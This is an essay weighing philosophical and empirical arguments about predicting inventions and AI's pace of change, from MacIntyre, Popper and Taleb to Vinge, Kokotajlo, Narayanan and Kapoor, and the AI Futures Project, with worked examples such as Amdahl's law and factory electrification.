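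Philosophers disagreed from the beginning about how much this damages the social sciences. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre concluded that scientific explanation in those fields was bound to fail because it requires a kind of predictability that their subjects lack. Charles Taylor, in *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), agreed with much of the paper but thought it did not need to rely on unpredictability. He held that many human events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of themselves help to make those events what they are. Morrison, in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972), rejected the position, objecting that it would leave no room for any social science. MacIntyre took a milder view in *After Virtue*, where he wrote that we can often explain after the event what we could not have predicted. He also listed things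 that people predict well, from daily schedules to the rise in colds every winter.

### Taleb on unplanned discoveries

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader, brought the argument to a much larger audience in *The Black Swan*. In the prologue, he defines a Black Swan as an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explainable once it has happened. Taleb thinks such events determine most of history and include most important technologies.

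Taleb retells the story of the wheel with a Stone Age planner who has to write a forecast for his tribe. If the planner leaves out the wheel, he will miss nearly everything that matters. But Taleb writes that if the planner can foresee the wheel, he knows what one looks like, and so he already knows how to build it. This last step is wrong, since Babbage had the design for his computer but not the tools to build it.

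Taleb goes further, writing that we could foresee inventions only in a world where everything conceivable had been invented. But people have conceived of many things that nobody has yet made, such as a space elevator.

He is more convincing about accidents in the laboratory. Alexander Fleming found penicillin because mold had contaminated an old experiment. Charles Townes, who helped invent the laser, wanted to split light beams, and his colleagues teased him about how irrelevant the work was. He was not thinking about repairing retinas, which became one of the laser's early uses. Viagra began as a drug for high blood pressure.

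In 1965 two radio astronomers at Bell Labs tried to get rid of a faint hiss in a large antenna, even cleaning out bird droppings. The hiss was radiation left over from the beginning of the universe. Taleb rightly tells this as a story about luck, but he also reports that the physicist Ralph Alpher had earlier arrived at the idea in theory. Scientists had the right kind of discovery in mind, but they doubted that anyone could ever measure the radiation and didn't know that the discovery was close.

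In the prologue Taleb writes that almost no technology of note came from design and planning. The atomic bomb and the Moon rocket are hard to reconcile with this claim, since both were enormous planned projects whose leaders knew what they wanted to build. Taleb could answer that the physics behind the bomb had not come from a plan, and two chemists did discover nuclear fission in 1938 while looking for something else. MacIntyre would have added that an organization that tries to make its work fully predictable tends to suppress the initiative it needs. Still, once fission was known, the next step could be planned.

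Taleb also argues that an event can be a Black Swan for some people and not for others. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. Likewise, an invention can astonish the public even though the engineers who worked on it for ten years expected it. When people say that nobody saw an invention coming, they often mean that hardly anyone outside the workshop did.

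### Deutsch and Kauffman on unknown possibilities

The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, distinguishes prediction from prophecy. According to Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, prediction is rationally based on present knowledge, while prophecy is based on a failure to imagine future knowledge. An astronomer who gives the date of an eclipse is predicting, whereas the physicist Albert Michelson was prophesying in 1894 when he declared that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades.

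Michelson's mistake was to expect too little, but Deutsch's distinction applies equally to someone who expects a specific breakthrough by a specific year. Deutsch also goes further than Popper's proof needs to. As noah's notes quotes him, he holds that no good explanation can predict an outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", when new knowledge will significantly affect it. A reason given on the same page is that people in 1900 had not thought of the internet at all, rather than thinking it unlikely.

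The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has an argument that would explain why the probabilities are missing. Before we can assign probabilities to the roll of a die, we have to list its six faces. Kauffman claims that nobody can make such a list for inventions, or for the evolution of living things. A screwdriver, for example, can turn a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. He argues that no procedure can list all its other uses, because each depends on what else is around and what somebody wants to do. One of his favorite stories is about engineers designing a tractor. The engine they needed was so heavy that it broke every frame they put it on. Then one of them noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the frame.

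Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for whatever lies one step beyond what now exists. Each invention enlarges it, so any list of what it contains would be out of date as soon as something new was invented.

This is probably the best version of the case, since it does not depend on whether a concept is radically new. A heavy engine and a frame are both ordinary. But the screwdriver is mainly an example of unpredictable use, which is closer to the effects of an invention than to its kind. Nobody can list every future use of a screwdriver, but an incomplete list is still useful. Anyone can predict that people will keep turning screws with it and rule out using it as a parachute.

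### Predicting a function without a design

A forecaster can often predict what a machine will do without predicting how it will work. In 1809 the English engineer George Cayley began to publish an account of a flying machine with fixed wings and a separate source of thrust. He understood that the main thing missing was a light enough engine. The Wright brothers flew 94 years later, using a gasoline engine, which was not available in 1809, and a method of control Cayley had not thought of. He got much of the design wrong or left it out, but he correctly predicted, on good grounds, that people would build such a machine.

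Someone can predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. The wheel story makes this easy to miss because a wheel is so simple that anyone who can describe it can nearly make it. If the Stone Age prophet had said only that people would one day move heavy loads without dragging them along the ground, he would have predicted something true and important without inventing anything.

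A club player who knows only that Garry Kasparov is stronger can be almost certain of losing to him at chess. But he cannot predict Kasparov's moves, because he would need to be about as good as Kasparov to do so.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a game of chess ends in one of three known ways, whereas research can end in something that has no name yet. They can also accept that people can predict small amounts of new knowledge within a familiar activity, as when a novelist who has not worked out her plot expects to finish the book, but deny that this extends to new kinds of knowledge.

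Defenders of this argument can also point out that even describing what an invention would do may require concepts people don't yet have. In 1700 someone could have wished to talk to a friend across the sea, but nobody could have asked for a machine to send messages by radio waves, because nobody knew radio waves existed. Leaving out such details makes a forecast easier to make but less informative. People can also describe a function that no invention ever performs. Alchemists knew exactly what they wanted a recipe for gold to do, but they never found one. Cayley had better grounds than they did, since birds were evidence that something heavier than air could fly.

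### Whether probabilities survive

Taleb supports his argument with a rule from statistics, the law of iterated expectations. In his version, if you expect to expect something at a future date, you already expect it now. For example, if you were sure that you would discover tomorrow that your boyfriend had been cheating on you, you would already be sure of it today and would act on it.

Written out, the law allows more than he suggests. It can be put as

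P(today) = average of P(tomorrow),

where P is the probability that someone gives to a claim, and the average weights each figure she might hold tomorrow by how likely she now thinks it is. Suppose an engineer gives a 40 percent chance that tomorrow's test will show her engine to be light enough. After the test her figure will be either 100 percent or zero. The average is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0, which is 40. She can't know today what she will know tomorrow, exactly as Popper insisted, and she has a perfectly coherent probability anyway. All the law forbids is expecting your opinion to move in a particular direction without moving it already.

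Deutsch would reply that testing an existing engine, with two possible results, is nothing like inventing something unheard of. He is suspicious of such probabilities in general. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview about Deutsch's views, Walker discusses whether it makes sense at all to quantify beliefs about scientific theories or the future. Kauffman's argument makes the objection more precise, because probabilities cannot be assigned without a list of possible outcomes.

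Many forecasts, though, need a list of only two possibilities. A machine that can do a given task will either exist by 2040 or not, and those two outcomes cover every case, including the ones nobody has imagined. The lack of a complete list of possible inventions therefore matters much less for predicting whether a named invention will arrive than for predicting what the next great invention will be.

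It is harder to say where the number should come from, though sometimes there is a record to go by. Roughly one in ten of the drugs that companies begin to test on people reaches the market, and a company can use that figure to plan without knowing which of its compounds will work. The figure would not have helped anyone foresee what Viagra would be used for. MacIntyre himself says we can predict that putting more qualified scientists on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more probable. He meant this as a commonplace, but it is a probabilistic forecast about the growth of knowledge, which Deutsch says no good explanation can provide.

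The defenders have a stronger case when a technology is wholly new. Thousands of drugs have gone through trials, but a new type of technology has no comparable record, so two sensible people may give it very different odds. That makes the odds weak but doesn't show that they are meaningless. Anyone who follows Deutsch strictly and calls them meaningless must give up low probabilities as well as high ones, and so cannot call a transforming invention unlikely.

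### Inventions that several people make at once

Two people often make the same invention or discovery independently at about the same time, which would be strange if inventions came from unique flashes of insight. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The wheel was probably also invented independently more than once, since people in the ancient Americas made wheeled figurines.

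The natural explanation is that the necessary technology and knowledge already existed. Once telegraph wires were common and physicists understood how a current could carry a varying signal, a telephone was within reach of anyone working on the problem. Someone who knew the field could then have seen that it was close without inventing it themselves.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, whose work MacIntyre cites, compared discoveries to ripe apples and scientists to blindfolded pickers. If a thousand people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples, then on average about 368 apples go to one person, about 264 go to two or more, and about 368 go to nobody. We should therefore expect many duplicate discoveries if many discoveries are within reach at once and nobody coordinates who pursues which. The model also counts against predicting when a discovery will be made from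 the fact that it is within reach, because more than a third of the ripe apples remain unpicked.

Defenders have good reasons to discount some cases of simultaneous invention. Taleb observes that when a mathematician announces a proof, others often produce similar proofs without having seen any details, because the news that a solution exists is "a big piece of the solution", so those proofs are not fully independent. Whether two people made the same invention also depends on how loosely one describes it, since Bell's telephone and Gray's were different devices. And it is much easier to tell that a discovery was due after somebody has made it. Hardly anyone thought so at the time, even about natural selection. At the end of the year in which Darwin and Wallace's papers were presented, the president of the society that heard them said there had been "no striking discovery" that year.

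Even so, it is difficult to hold both that an invention was inconceivable and that two strangers conceived of it in the same year.

### How much of the claim is left

The argument is strongest when it concerns what kind of thing will be invented, and the invention depends on facts or concepts nobody yet has. No one in 1850 could have had good grounds for predicting a nuclear reactor, because no one knew about radioactivity. The argument is weaker when an invention only combines familiar parts, and weaker still when forecasters predict what an invention will do without specifying its design.

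The wheel argument does not apply to predicting dates. The Stone Age prophet who invents the wheel by describing it may still not know whether anyone will build one in his lifetime. MacIntyre's other three sources of unpredictability make dates hard to predict, but he did not claim that they make prediction logically impossible. He even suggested keeping careful records of failed predictions, since he guessed that the errors would not be random.

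The effects of an invention can be foreseen only in part. They depend partly on later inventions, as cavalry depended on the short bow, and to that extent Popper's proof covers them. They also depend on uses that nobody has thought of, as Kauffman says. But some effects follow from what a machine is for. Anyone who foresaw the automobile could also have foreseen that it would sometimes hit pedestrians.

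Artificial general intelligence does not look like a radically new concept by MacIntyre's standard. Everyone has the concepts of a mind and a machine, and can combine them as people once combined bird and machine to imagine aircraft. MacIntyre did so himself in *After Virtue*, where he wrote that he saw no reason why we might not one day build computers that move about, reflect, cooperate, compete and make decisions. But he thought such machines could not escape unpredictability, because they would be unable to foresee their own radically new ideas for the same reasons that we cannot foresee ours.

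## The case that AI will make the future unrecognizable

Popper argued that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Vernor Vinge thought that once machines were much cleverer than people, people could foresee almost nothing. Past surprises do not by themselves show that another is coming, so Vinge and others who expect AI to make the future radically strange each add a reason to expect a very large change. These reasons differ a good deal in quality.

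### Vinge's wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He thought it might come from computers, from large networks and their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvements to the brain. He based this forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

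Vinge drew on evolution to explain why he expected a break with the past. Natural selection solves a problem by trying out solutions on living animals, which takes many generations. People can try out solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds that could do this far faster still to differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. He called their arrival the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded".

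He thought science fiction writers had felt this first. They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead. Now they found an "opaque wall across the future", so close that even a civilization spread over the planets seemed to lie behind it. A novelist can't work out what a character far cleverer than himself would do.

Popper's limit on prediction applies in every century, because people always have something left to discover. Vinge's limit applies only beyond a particular point in time, and he forecast events before that point, such as machines taking over increasingly high-level work.

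A mind like ours that merely ran faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity", would not be enough to create this horizon. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought the profound difference would come from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind, and complained that most speculation concerned the weak kind.

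Vinge himself speculated about what would come after the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and he thought they might use humanlike minds as components for dull jobs like signal processing. He admitted that he was relying only on analogies. These guesses are reasonable, but anyone who takes his line about discarding our models literally has no grounds for making them.

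A post in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* proposes a less absolute limit on prediction. Some creatures survive among people because they can cope with the few parts of human behavior that matter to them. A mouse can tell when the kitchen is quiet without understanding the rest of human life. In the same way, we might draw simple conclusions about minds whose thoughts we could never follow. This seems right, but mice have had thousands of generations to adapt to people, while the dodo, which had no such experience, died out within about a century of meeting sailors.

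Vinge also took seriously the possibility that he was wrong. He wrote that if the Singularity could not happen, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers would not be able to automate the design of increasingly complex chips. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his list of his essays, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

### Urban's shrinking intervals

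Tim Urban's story about George Washington is one step in a longer sequence. In *The AI Revolution*, Urban (2015) measures progress in "Die Progress Units". One unit is how far into the future someone would have to travel to die of shock at what they found.

In the text that Gizmodo republished, a man from 12,000 BC brings someone forward from 12,000 years earlier and shows him around, but the visitor is bored. To shock a visitor to death, the man would have to go back more than 100,000 years and find someone who had never seen fire or heard language. The number of years needed for a fatal shock therefore shrinks from over 100,000 to about 12,000 after farming began, and then to a couple of hundred after the industrial revolution.

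This looks like a trend, but it gives almost no help with the length of the next unit. The first drop is by a factor of about eight, and the second by about 45, counting from 1750 to the year Urban wrote. If the unit shrank by another factor of eight, the next lethal shock would arrive around 2048. If it shrank by 45 again, it should have arrived in 2021, when a visitor from 2015 would have been puzzled by the masks but would have recognized the phones. (These dates are not Urban's.)

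The intervals are also guesses. Nobody knows when people first spoke, and they used fire long before 100,000 years ago. Urban chose stopping points near the start of farming and industry, which people usually regard as the great changes, so he was bound to find long periods of little change between them. Economic growth is a less subjective measure of acceleration, although it has its own problems.

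His travelers also skip the years in between. Someone born in 1900 who died in 1990 lived through most of the changes that are supposed to kill Washington, and mostly got used to them. People who live through such changes gradually can find the result ordinary even if a visitor from today would not recognize it, unless the changes come too fast for them to adjust.

### Five hundred years in five

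Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has tried to convey what such a speed would feel like. Twyman's *The Approach of the 2030s* reproduces part of a February 2026 post in which Kokotajlo imagines trillions of superhuman AIs that think and act at least a hundred times faster than people. For comparison, he describes an ordinary person who lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else.

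This person experiences the 500 years as five. Each of his years covers a century, each month a little over eight years, and each day more than three months. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, 39 years into the century that began in 1820, so the book comes out in May of the person's fourth year.

Daily life hardly changes at first. In the first year Henry VIII breaks with Rome in February and the Spanish Armada fails in September, but in December people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. Late in the second year somebody builds a steam engine, which pumps water out of mines and seems unimportant. In the fourth year railways appear in January, the telegraph in March and the telephone in July. The Wright brothers fly in November, and a world war starts in December.

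So even on Kokotajlo's account, the world could still be fairly familiar after three years of hundredfold acceleration. To expect otherwise, his readers have to make the further assumption that the centuries of progress produced by AI would resemble the nineteenth century more than the sixteenth. That is plausible, since organized science is much larger now than it was in the sixteenth century.

A bigger assumption is that faster thinking directly speeds up historical change. In the story, everything around the slow Englishman is fast, including the weather. He sees a hundred harvests in each of his years, and ships cross the Atlantic in less than a day of his time. Faster AIs would speed up only the thinking. Wheat would still need a season to grow, and a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years. *The Renaissance Foom*, a similar piece that compresses a century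 into one year, mentions that a pamphlet could get from Wittenberg to London in seventeen days. To a mind running a hundred times faster than ours, that delivery would seem to take more than four and a half years.

A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. Let *w* be the share of the time needed for progress that goes on waiting for things that thought cannot hurry, and let *s* be how many times faster the rest becomes. Then

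overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*).

With thinking a hundred times faster, the formula gives these results:

| Share of time spent waiting | Overall speed-up | Time for 500 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times | 5 years |
| 1 percent | About 50 times | About 10 years |
| 10 percent | About 9 times | About 55 years |
| 50 percent | About 2 times | About 250 years |

Kokotajlo's figure of five years is in the top row. Even a small share of waiting changes the answer a lot, and nobody knows the true share. It surely differs by field, with almost no waiting in pure mathematics and a great deal in medicine. The share could also fall, since a trillion AIs might run many experiments at once or find ways to do without some of them.

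Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, quotes the comparison and defends a loose version of it. He thinks superhuman AI could achieve five centuries of human progress in "five years or so". He grants that it might take longer, because some kinds of work have to happen in sequence, but thinks it might also take less time, because the AIs would be smarter as well as faster.

More cautious estimates are still startling. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. That is a tenfold speed-up, close to the third row of the table, though Forethought did not reach it by this formula. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, tries to judge how much particular fields might speed up. He calls the resulting predictions radical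 by most standards but tamer than science fiction visions of a singularity. Working field by field seems the better method, because a single multiplier for all of history hides important differences between fields.

Kokotajlo's comparison also shows that the future could become unrecognizable without AI. England in 2020 would bewilder someone from 1520, even though it changed at the usual pace. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point in *AI is Acceleration*, on Overcoming Bias, arguing that most worries about AI are really worries about the future. He expects the world to drift further from what suits our instincts with or without AI, but sooner with it. If Hanson is right, AI mainly reduces the time people have to adapt, which is a significant loss.

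Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning runaway improvement that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, who debated him, put the chance at around 20 percent. Both thought either number was high enough to need a serious plan.

### Newman's threshold

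In Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, Steve Newman says there is a strong case that AI will bring what he calls the "Unrecognizable Age" within fifty years, because AI may be approaching a threshold. He considers predictions of massive change in the next few years unrealistic.

He gives the example of a virus, which dies out if each infected person infects 0.9 others on average but can spread through a population if that number is 1.1. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases, the twentieth round of infection produces about 12 new cases at the lower rate and about 670 at the higher one. He says farming similarly had little impact until it gave a tribe more food than hunting and gathering did.

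Newman's threshold for AI is adaptability. Until now, when a machine took over one job, people moved to another that no machine could do. Newman thinks AI may become the first technology more adaptable than we are, and could then learn the new jobs faster than people could retrain for them.

If he is right, we can infer little about AI's later effects from its modest effects so far. But we cannot use the argument to estimate how far away the threshold is, because nobody has a scale for adaptability like the one epidemiologists have for disease, where they can estimate how many people each patient infects and know that the critical value is one. Newman tries to address this by looking at AI every 25 years. In 1950 computers could not play a decent game of checkers, by 2000 one had beaten the world chess champion, and in 2025 AI could converse on any subject. These examples show how much AI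 has improved, but it is harder to establish how much further it has to go.

One of his readers doubted that AI was becoming more adaptable. The reader's father wanted to transcribe handwritten documents. An older model produced gibberish and could not be taught to do better, but a newer one did it well enough to be useful. The reader saw this as a gain in ability rather than adaptability, and worried that progress would slow where data are scarce. That worry is fair for fields like medicine, but it makes little difference to a clerk who loses his job whether the old model learned the work or a company replaced it with a new one.

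Newman accepts that regulation, politics and other bottlenecks will slow AI down, but only "for a while". To show how AI might get around them, he imagines a project in 2055 that lands ten thousand robots on Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, where they can build without permits. The robots double their number every year, reaching about ten million by 2065, and then every six months, reaching about ten trillion by 2075.

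The arithmetic is correct, but the robots can multiply like this only if they can make every part of themselves, including the computer chips. If even a few parts have to come from Earth, the colony can grow only as fast as rockets, which need permits, can deliver them. Newman says that what really happens will be "much more complicated and clever and stupid", and he doesn't offer the Ceres scenario as a forecast.

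### Whether factory farming could survive

Dickens draws a much more specific conclusion in a March 2026 post for animal advocates, many of whom ask how transformative AI will affect factory farming. He thinks the question makes little sense because he considers only two futures plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligence makes the world radically weird. He doesn't find it plausible that transformative AI will arrive and factory farming will persist.

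He reasons that AGI would speed up research and also be better than people at campaigning, lobbying and policy, so today's politics would not last after it arrived. A civilization that could build self-replicating space probes could also easily grow meat without animals and sell it for less than ordinary meat.

This argument works better for AGI than for transformative AI. A technology can change society as much as the industrial revolution did without being able to do everything, and industrialization made factory farming possible. The commenter Hodz described such a case, in which AI replaces programmers but never investigative journalists or nurses. Dickens replied that programming and mathematics are the skills needed to improve AI, so this stage would not last long. He may be right, but improving AI also requires chips, electricity and data, which programming alone can't supply.

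Another commenter, Hazo, raised an objection that applies however capable AI becomes. If AI does what people want, animal farming may continue because people may still want meat from animals. Many already find cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, unnatural and disgusting. This is a good reason to doubt that animal farming will end, but a weaker reason to expect factory farms, because the same people say they want their meat from animals that live outdoors.

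The commenter titotal objected that the future Dickens described was not especially weird, because he had just assumed that superintelligence would soon build every technology anyone had ever proposed. Such a list is itself a confident forecast, and titotal expected the real future to be much less predictable. The comment imagined someone from 1965 learning that immensely powerful computers now fit in a pocket but that people have gone no farther into space than the Moon.

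The example is well chosen because it contains two opposite errors. The visitor from 1965 would have expected too much of rockets and too little of computers. No law of physics kept astronauts from Mars. Governments decided that the trip was not worth the money, and a list of what physics allows leaves out such decisions. (Not everyone missed the computers, however. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted home computers and portable personal communications equipment in 1965.)

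Dickens conceded part of this, calling it "pretty reasonable" to set AI aside when making plans because it is too unpredictable. He objected to partial predictions, such as that AGI will solve the technical problems of cultivated meat but regulators will still obstruct it. He argued that anyone who finds AGI too unpredictable should not predict which technical problems it will solve either.

In a footnote he made the same point about an article that held today's institutions fixed to make its analysis useful in practice. He wrote that extreme uncertainty might justify making no prediction, but that predicting institutions won't change "is still a prediction". near.blog's *The Future Is Weird* similarly complains that people in AI companies often treat humanity as a constant while only the technology varies.

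Dickens is right about this, although the article he criticized had admitted the limitation. An engineer can ignore friction in a first calculation without believing it doesn't exist, but the assumption becomes a forecast when somebody spends money on the result. Still, Dickens's answer only shows that his opponents are forecasting too. It doesn't make his own forecast more likely. He suggested assuming instead that the first superintelligence will become a world government and follow a written constitution. He called this more likely than no change, though still unlikely, and gave no evidence for the ranking.

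### An unimaginable future with known machines in it

One can consistently predict that the future will be unimaginable and that it will contain particular technologies. Dickens's list includes Dyson spheres (swarms of collectors that capture a star's energy), molecular nanotechnology, digital minds and self-replicating probes, and ends with stranger things that nobody has conceived of. Someone in 1800 could have predicted flying machines and much else that nobody could then imagine, and would have been right about both.

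It is harder to give good evidence for both claims at once. Dickens believes in self-replicating probes because living things already copy themselves, and in molecular nanotechnology because the engineer Eric Drexler has argued that it is possible in theory. Both reasons rely on present-day science. Anyone who agrees with Vinge that our models must be discarded cannot also use those models to predict such machines.

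The two claims fit together better if only some of our models fail. Physics would probably still hold after superintelligence arrives, while economics and political science might not. In that case we could say something about what a superintelligence would be able to build, but much less about what it would choose to build. It might have no use for the energy of a whole star, or know a better source. Dickens makes a similar distinction when he says nobody can predict an AGI's strategies but anyone can predict it will speed up most work. He does not apply this distinction to his list, where he goes from what would be possible to what will exist.

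A long list is also riskier than it looks. If each of his four named technologies had an independent 80 percent chance of appearing, there would be only a 41 percent chance of getting all four, but a 99.8 percent chance of getting at least one. The chances are not independent, since all four technologies depend on somebody building superintelligence. Still, a forecaster who says only that something enormous will happen is much more likely to be right than one who names the technologies.

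Detailed scenarios can be useful even if their authors do not expect them to come true. In AI 2027, their account of how superhuman AI might arrive, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that they had set themselves "an impossible task". They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than a hundred people, and wrote two endings that start from roughly the same premises. At most one of the endings can happen, so in that respect the scenario is more modest than Dickens's list.

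## The case that AI will spread like earlier machines, and the reply from horses

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI may matter as much as electricity did. But electricity took decades to change how people worked, and they expect AI to take decades too. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier tools did.

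Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. AI companies can invent methods very quickly without speeding up the other two steps much. Use spreads slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had reviewed about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

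They give a medical example of why people are cautious. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, an input that is useless to a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis yet.

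Ordinary office work has fewer such dangers, but people still need time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, yet they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Products that must learn from the real world are also slow to build. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took over two decades because engineers could not safely expand the practice faster.

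Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there will be a single moment when AI takes over the economy. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses most of its value and people move on to work that machines can't yet do. In their newsletter, named *AI as Normal Technology* after the essay, they deny that any threshold of capability will bring sudden effects.

### How factories changed over to electric motors

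Their main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who studied why electricity took so long to make factories more productive. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electricity had to replace. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work.

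Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Most owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895 a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Engineers then began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and later each machine its own motor.

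The big gains came only when each machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, owners could put up light, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. But an owner with a sound steam-powered mill had little reason to tear it down. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to owners keeping such mills, and some of it to the price of electricity, which did not fall much until the First World War.

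According to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, when 3 percent of homes had electric light. The factory share was just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. For some three decades before 1919, manufacturers' output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the labor and capital they used. In the 1920s it grew more than 5 percent a year faster. David and Wright attribute only part of this faster growth to motors. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, so employers became choosier in hiring and kept workers longer.

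Factory electrification is good evidence for a long delay, since thirty-six years passed between the first electric factory machinery and the year when electric motors supplied half the power. It is weaker evidence that change is gradual once it starts, because their share of the power rose from under 5 percent to nearly 80 percent in thirty years.

The change looks steadier when measured by the odds, meaning the share of power that came from motors divided by the share that didn't. The odds were about 1 to 19 in 1899 and about even by 1919, a nineteenfold rise in twenty years, or a little over fourfold per decade. Another fourfold rise would take the share to 80 percent, almost exactly what it was in 1929. A forecaster in 1919 who knew both earlier figures could have made this calculation, but would have had to guess that the odds would keep growing at the same rate. A forecaster in 1899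 would have had much less evidence to use.

### Short forecasts and long ones

Brooks begins his list of seven forecasting mistakes with the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. His example is GPS. The American armed forces began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely. They first used the system in combat in 1991, did not generally accept it until the early 2000s, and nearly canceled it several times. GPS now synchronizes the electrical grid and helps farmers choose which seed to plant in each part of a field, two uses its designers had not considered.

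Amara's saying is hard to use as a forecast because the short run has no stated length. Brooks thinks people probably underestimate the long-run effects of AI, and he objects mainly to the dates they give. But he has had trouble with dates himself. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and that AI was a long way from being able to improve AI. In 2025 the head of Microsoft said AI wrote 30 percent of the company's code.

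Another mistake on his list is to treat future technology as magic. Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who wouldn't know how it worked and so couldn't tell what it was unable to do. Newton might guess that it would run forever without charging, or that it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people argue about AGI in the same way, giving it unlimited powers because nobody knows its limits. That is a fair complaint about some arguments, but the same ignorance also prevents anyone from saying that the limits are low.

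The economist Daron Acemoglu limits his forecast to ten years. In 2024 he estimated that AI would affect a little under 5 percent of the work in the American economy within a decade and cut the cost of that work by roughly 15 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. The estimate depends mostly on how much work companies will find it profitable to hand over to AI, and Acemoglu based that figure on studies of AI systems that existed when he wrote. A ten-year forecast of little change in factory power would have been quite accurate in 1899, but the same forecast would have been wrong in 1919.

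### The reply that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that they looked at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The reply cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

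These numbers count anyone who uses AI at all, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point was that most people used it only a little. The AI Futures Project answers that hours of use are a poor measure of AI's importance. In 2025, for example, journalists noticed that President Trump's new tariffs matched a formula that several popular AI models suggested when asked. An official could get such a formula in one session. The government denied using AI for it, so this only illustrates what could happen.

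The group also thinks that most people's use of AI hardly matters to its forecast. What matters is use by governments, armed forces and, above all, AI companies, which are lightly regulated and skilled at using their own products. The group expects AI to start improving itself two to ten years after its 2025 reply. On self-driving cars, it points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades. Existing AI learns less from each hour on the road than a teenager does, and the group sees no reason why that should last.

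Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when it begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no jump, but replies that the slope of Mount Everest has no jumps either, and nobody would want to ski down it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, makes the related objection that AI's effects may well arrive gradually "at first", but that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies.

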